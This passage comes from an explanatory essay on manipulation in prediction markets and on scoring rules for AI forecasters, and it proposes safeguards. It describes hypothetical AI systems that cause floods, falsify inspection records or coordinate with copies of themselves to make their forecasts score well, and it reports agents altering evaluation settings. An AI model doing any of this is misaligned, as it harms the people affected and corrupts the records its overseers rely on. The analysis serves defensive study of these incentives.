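After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of the windows. In the 6% of windows where the odds were still close to even just before the end, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. About a quarter of the price movement in these windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted. The larger jump near even odds fits the *q*(1 − *q*) argument, but it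 also has a simpler explanation. Even odds at the last moment mean the price is close to the line, so a small push can decide the result.

Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push ran against it. Traders who were only protecting themselves against losses on the contract would have had little reason to push then, because the value of a nearly decided contract hardly changes with the price of Bitcoin.

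The study also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the others. This is weaker evidence of intent than the price reversals and the upset results, which don't depend on how the researchers picked the accounts. They picked these accounts because they had profited in the manipulated windows, and lucky traders picked the same way could also break even elsewhere.

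*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) distinguishes price manipulation, in which traders try to move the market's own price, from outcome manipulation, in which they change what they do outside the market. Earlier research had given little reason to worry about manipulation of prediction markets, but much of it concerned price manipulation. Findings that prices soon recover from such attempts are not evidence that markets are safe from outcome manipulation.

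### Scores that do not reward harm

If officials can't stop a forecaster from acting, they can try to ensure that harmful actions never increase its reward. Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied this problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), after noting that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism. According to Di and colleagues, the US Congress had shut down a proposed market over that fear.

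Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, explain the work of Shi and colleagues using the example of a company that asks its programmers when a piece of software will be ready. A programmer who has bet on a delay could work slowly to win the bet. Shi and colleagues call a scoring rule "principal-aligned" if it never gives forecasters a reason to harm the principal, the person running the forecast. They work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

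A bonus can give the Brier score this property. Suppose the programmer believes that the software has a probability *q* of being on time. Under the plain Brier score the expected reward is −*q*(1 − *q*), so a programmer who thinks the chance is 50% can improve it from −0.25 to zero by sabotaging the release and forecasting a delay. Now suppose the company adds a bonus of 1 whenever the software is on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest reporting is still best. The expected reward becomes

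*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*²

This always rises with *q*, so the programmer gains by making an on-time release more likely. Sabotage now lowers the expected reward from 0.25 to zero. A smaller bonus isn't enough. With a bonus of 0.5, a programmer who thinks the chance is 20% expects −0.06 from honest work and can still do better by making sure the release is late.

The drawback of a principal-aligned market is its cost. In the type of market that Shi and colleagues study, each forecaster earns only the improvement over the previous forecast, so most payments cancel out and adding forecasters doesn't raise the maximum cost. A principal-aligned version has to give each forecaster a separate reason to prefer the good outcome, so in the worst case the cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues found a similar result when the forecasters' possible actions are limited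 or the principal's preferences are uncertain.

Overpayment matters less if the reward is a number in an AI system's training. But the bonus still requires officials to say which outcomes they prefer, and a system rewarded whenever the dam holds might empty the reservoir and leave a city without water. The bonus also depends on the recorded outcome, so it strengthens the motive to falsify the record to show good news. Suppose a system gives the dam a 90% chance of passing an inspection, and the dam fails it. Changing "failed" to "passed" in the record would gain the system 0.8 under the plain Brier score and 1.8 with the bonus.

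Di and colleagues examine a different protection, which is that forecasters have reasons to act that are unrelated to their forecasts. In their model, two employees work on a project while betting on whether it will succeed. If the employees have a strong enough reason of their own to work hard or not to, within certain limits, they work exactly as they would have without the betting and forecast truthfully. If they don't care how hard they work, they may slack off and misreport what they expect.

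Opening a gate may have no downside for an AI system, so the officials would have to penalize it for interfering. Fixing an outcome improves the system's plain Brier score by at most 0.25. If the officials detect interference one time in 20, a penalty above 5 would outweigh that gain. A system would lose 5 points by being certain and wrong on five questions.

### Why competition does not remove the motive

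Hudson proposes zero-sum scoring, which rewards forecasters only for beating their rivals. This works if forecasters influence events only through their forecasts and all know the true probabilities. A system that can act secretly breaks the second condition, because its rivals don't know what it is about to do.

Suppose the road has a 10% chance of flooding, and a rival without access to the gates honestly forecasts 10%. If the system also forecasts 10%, the two tie. If it forecasts 100% and then floods the road, its penalty is zero and the rival's is 0.81. Competition makes the rival's error part of the system's reward, so the system gains most by causing an outcome the rival thought unlikely.

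| Chance of a flood without interference | Saving on the plain Brier score from fixing the outcome | Lead over an honest rival from causing a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Under zero-sum scoring, the system gains most by causing something that everyone else considers almost impossible. The same is true if officials credit a system only for improving on a market price, which is otherwise a sensible way to deal with copying. In the Paris bet, for example, a forecaster who knew that someone would heat the sensor could have beaten the market's Brier score by 0.99 on that question.

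The acting system keeps its lead only if its rival can't see the planned gate movements, because a rival that could see them would also predict a flood and tie. Officials can therefore reduce the motive to cause a flood by giving every forecaster the acting system's plans and logs, provided that these are complete.

### Evidence about AI systems

According to OpenAI, AI agents altered evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026. This incident is a reason to take interference with records seriously, although the agents were not trying to make forecasts come true. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI system that made scored forecasts and also had the means to change the outcomes or the records. Hudson's toy networks could influence the simulated user only through their predictions.

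Researchers could run a direct test in a game such as Freeciv. A model would play one civilisation and forecast what will happen to it. The researchers would then pick some of the forecasts at random to be scored, and tell the model which ones before it plays on. If the model steers the game to suit its forecasts, the scored ones should come true more often than the unscored ones.

Officials could do something similar with real dams. If the system runs the gates at 200 dams, they can choose 100 at random and ask it to forecast floods only at those. Floods should be about equally common in both groups, and an outside forecaster should find them equally easy to predict in both. A clear difference would suggest that being asked for a forecast changes how the system runs the gates.

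### Safeguards

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which is also a reasonable standard for forecast questions. Settling a question with several independent sources helps most against false records. If Polymarket had used the median of three Paris weather stations, heating one sensor would have changed the result little or not at all. Instead, according to NPR, it switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, so the bets still depend on a single device.

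The sources have to make independent observations. The same planted article can mislead three AI agents that look up an answer on the web, and three official reports may repeat the same faulty reading. Keeping the raw data also helps, because someone can then check a suspicious result later.

Extra sources don't help when someone has changed the event itself, because accurate sources will all report the change. Polymarket's Bitcoin contract already settled on an average across major exchanges, but traders still moved that average. Averaging over time largely stopped them. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in only the final ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues found that the signs of manipulation then largely disappeared, and that traders did not adapt by spreading their pushes over the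 whole minute. Longer windows also seem to help. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled, late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

For the dam, the officials could use the average seepage over a month, measured by several gauges, instead of one reading on 1 June. This would protect them against brief interference, but not against a system that controls the reservoir for the whole month.

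A stronger precaution is to ask only about things the system can't affect. Officials can score the gate-operating system on its forecasts of rainfall in the mountains and leave its flood forecasts out of the score. They can also ask about past events, which the system can't change, though it could still alter the records of them. But this precaution excludes many of the questions officials care about most, and it is hard to know what a system with internet access and money can't affect. Such a system could, for example, pay someone to heat a sensor.

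Officials can also separate the forecaster from any system that acts. The forecaster would have no control over the gates, no money and no way to send messages, and would research using saved web pages instead of the live internet. This removes the most direct routes to manipulation, but it fails if whoever runs the gates tries to help the forecaster score well. If another copy of the same model runs the gates, it may work out what the forecaster predicted without communication, because it would have made the same prediction. Officials can make this harder by using an unrelated model for the gates and not telling it which questions they have asked. The developer's employees can also interfere, and they have a motive if sales depend on the system's record.
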